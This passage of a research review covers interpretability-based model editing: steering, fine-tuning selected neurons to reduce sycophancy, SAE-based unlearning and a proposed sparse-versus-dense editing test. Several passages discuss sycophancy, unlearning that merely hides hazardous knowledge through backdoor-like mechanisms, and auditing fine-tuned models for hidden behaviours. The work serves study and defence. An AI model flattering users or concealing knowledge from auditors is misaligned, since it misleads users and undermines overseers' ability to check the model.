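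Edits written by AI may also be less novel than they look. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, ZhiW (2026) studied an edit that GPT-6 Astra made to improve a small language model's mathematics, and found that it was a form of activation steering. The edit pushed the activations in a fixed direction by an amount that depended on their current values.

The best repair for this flaw was to delete very weak neutral particles before they reached the model, without editing the weights. This left only 0.01 of the flaw and changed nothing else. It worked only because the researchers could specify exactly which inputs caused the flaw, which is rarely possible for faults such as flattery or deception.

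### Editing through neurons

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) presents a method for reducing sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The method first trains a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from SAE features. It then maps the classifier's weights back onto the model's own neurons and selects the neurons with the largest values. Finally, it fine-tunes only those neurons, which make up 2.8% of the neurons in a model with 9 billion parameters and 3.2% in one with 2 billion.

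Freezing 97% of the neurons limits where side effects can start, but in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining 3% would be nearly 14,000 neurons, far too many to check by hand for other uses. The method also chooses neurons that help to *detect* sycophancy, which may not be the ones that cause it. The results of Hase and colleagues are a reason to compare the chosen neurons with an equal number of random ones.

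Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer a model and detect harmful text, without any training. A Claude agent or a similarity search picked the neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. Adding a neuron's value vector to the residual stream as a steering vector pushed the model towards a concept about as well as steering methods that need training. As detectors of harmful text, neurons were generally better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

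Comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original models also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden through the fine-tuning. This is useful for editing because an engineer has to notice a fault before repairing it.

Steering is only a temporary edit, though, and a method that steers about as well as others may still have side effects. Steering also requires less precision than removing one fact while keeping related facts.

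### Hiding knowledge and removing it

An edit can pass every test of a model's answers and still leave the old knowledge inside. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of an answer that the model should forget. Deleting the neuron lowers its contribution to 0. An edit could instead create a second neuron that fires on the same topic and subtracts 4, for a total of −1. Both edits will make the model fail a test on the topic, but disabling the second neuron restores the full 3.

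Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Some of the mechanisms resembled a backdoor, where particular inputs switch a behaviour on or off. Monet's removals and SCAN's edits also leave the old weights in place, but their designs make this obvious.

Edits through SAE features can have the same problem. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Setting the relevant features to zero didn't work, so they had to make the features' activations negative. One possible reason is that other parts of the model also supported the answers. A strongly negative value can cancel that support, but this would suppress the remaining knowledge without removing it.

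Using a single feature could make the models fail some of the questions with few side effects on other subjects. Using several features covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method that doesn't use SAEs.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging. Its method, PISCES, removes features related to a concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, directly from the weights. The paper reports that PISCES erases concepts more effectively and robustly than earlier methods, with less damage to other knowledge.

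Whether an edit hides or removes knowledge probably matters little for the physics model, because its users want it to ignore weak particles and nobody has a reason to undo the repair. The difference matters a great deal when someone might try to recover the knowledge. One test is to retrain the edited model on a little relevant text and see how quickly the knowledge returns, as Shilov and colleagues did after deleting the neurons they had reserved for biology.

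### A matched test

These experiments use different models, edits and measures, so they can't show whether a sparse model is easier to edit than a dense one. Monet's comparison with a dense model comes closest, but its edits were weak and removed unequal shares of the two models. A fairer test would make the same edit in a dense model and a model that is sparse by design, with the same training data and the same loss.

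A suitable comparison would be to edit both the Sparse Transformer and the dense model with about the same loss, so that hungry characters look for something to drink instead of something to eat. The edit should still work when a story is reworded, for example to mention a rumbling stomach. A bored character should still look for something to do, and the loss on unrelated stories should stay the same.

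Each model should get the best edit available for it. The researchers should edit the sparse model by changing the neurons whose descriptions fit, and the dense model by trying edits to neurons and transcoder features as well as ordinary fine-tuning. They should also fine-tune the sparse model, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether an advantage came from readable neurons or from the sparse design alone.

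They should also adjust every edit until it works equally often, perhaps on 95% of reworded prompts, before comparing the damage, because a weak edit nearly always looks precise. If one edit succeeds half the time and does a quarter of the damage of another that always succeeds, we don't know how much damage the first would do if it were made strong enough to always succeed.

Another control would change random neurons in the sparse model that fire as often as the chosen ones. These neurons fire so rarely that changing almost any of them would do little harm to other behaviours, so the chosen neurons must also change the intended behaviour. The researchers could also retrain each edited model on the original stories and count how many tokens it needs before hungry characters look for food again.

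If editing the readable neurons did less damage than fine-tuning the sparse model or any edit to the dense one, their readability would be the likely reason. If fine-tuning the sparse model worked just as well, sparsity might still make editing safer, but nobody would need to read the neurons first. Testing several behaviours and training runs would show whether the result depended on one convenient neuron. Researchers could then repeat the test on Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense Python models, using the quotation-mark edit.
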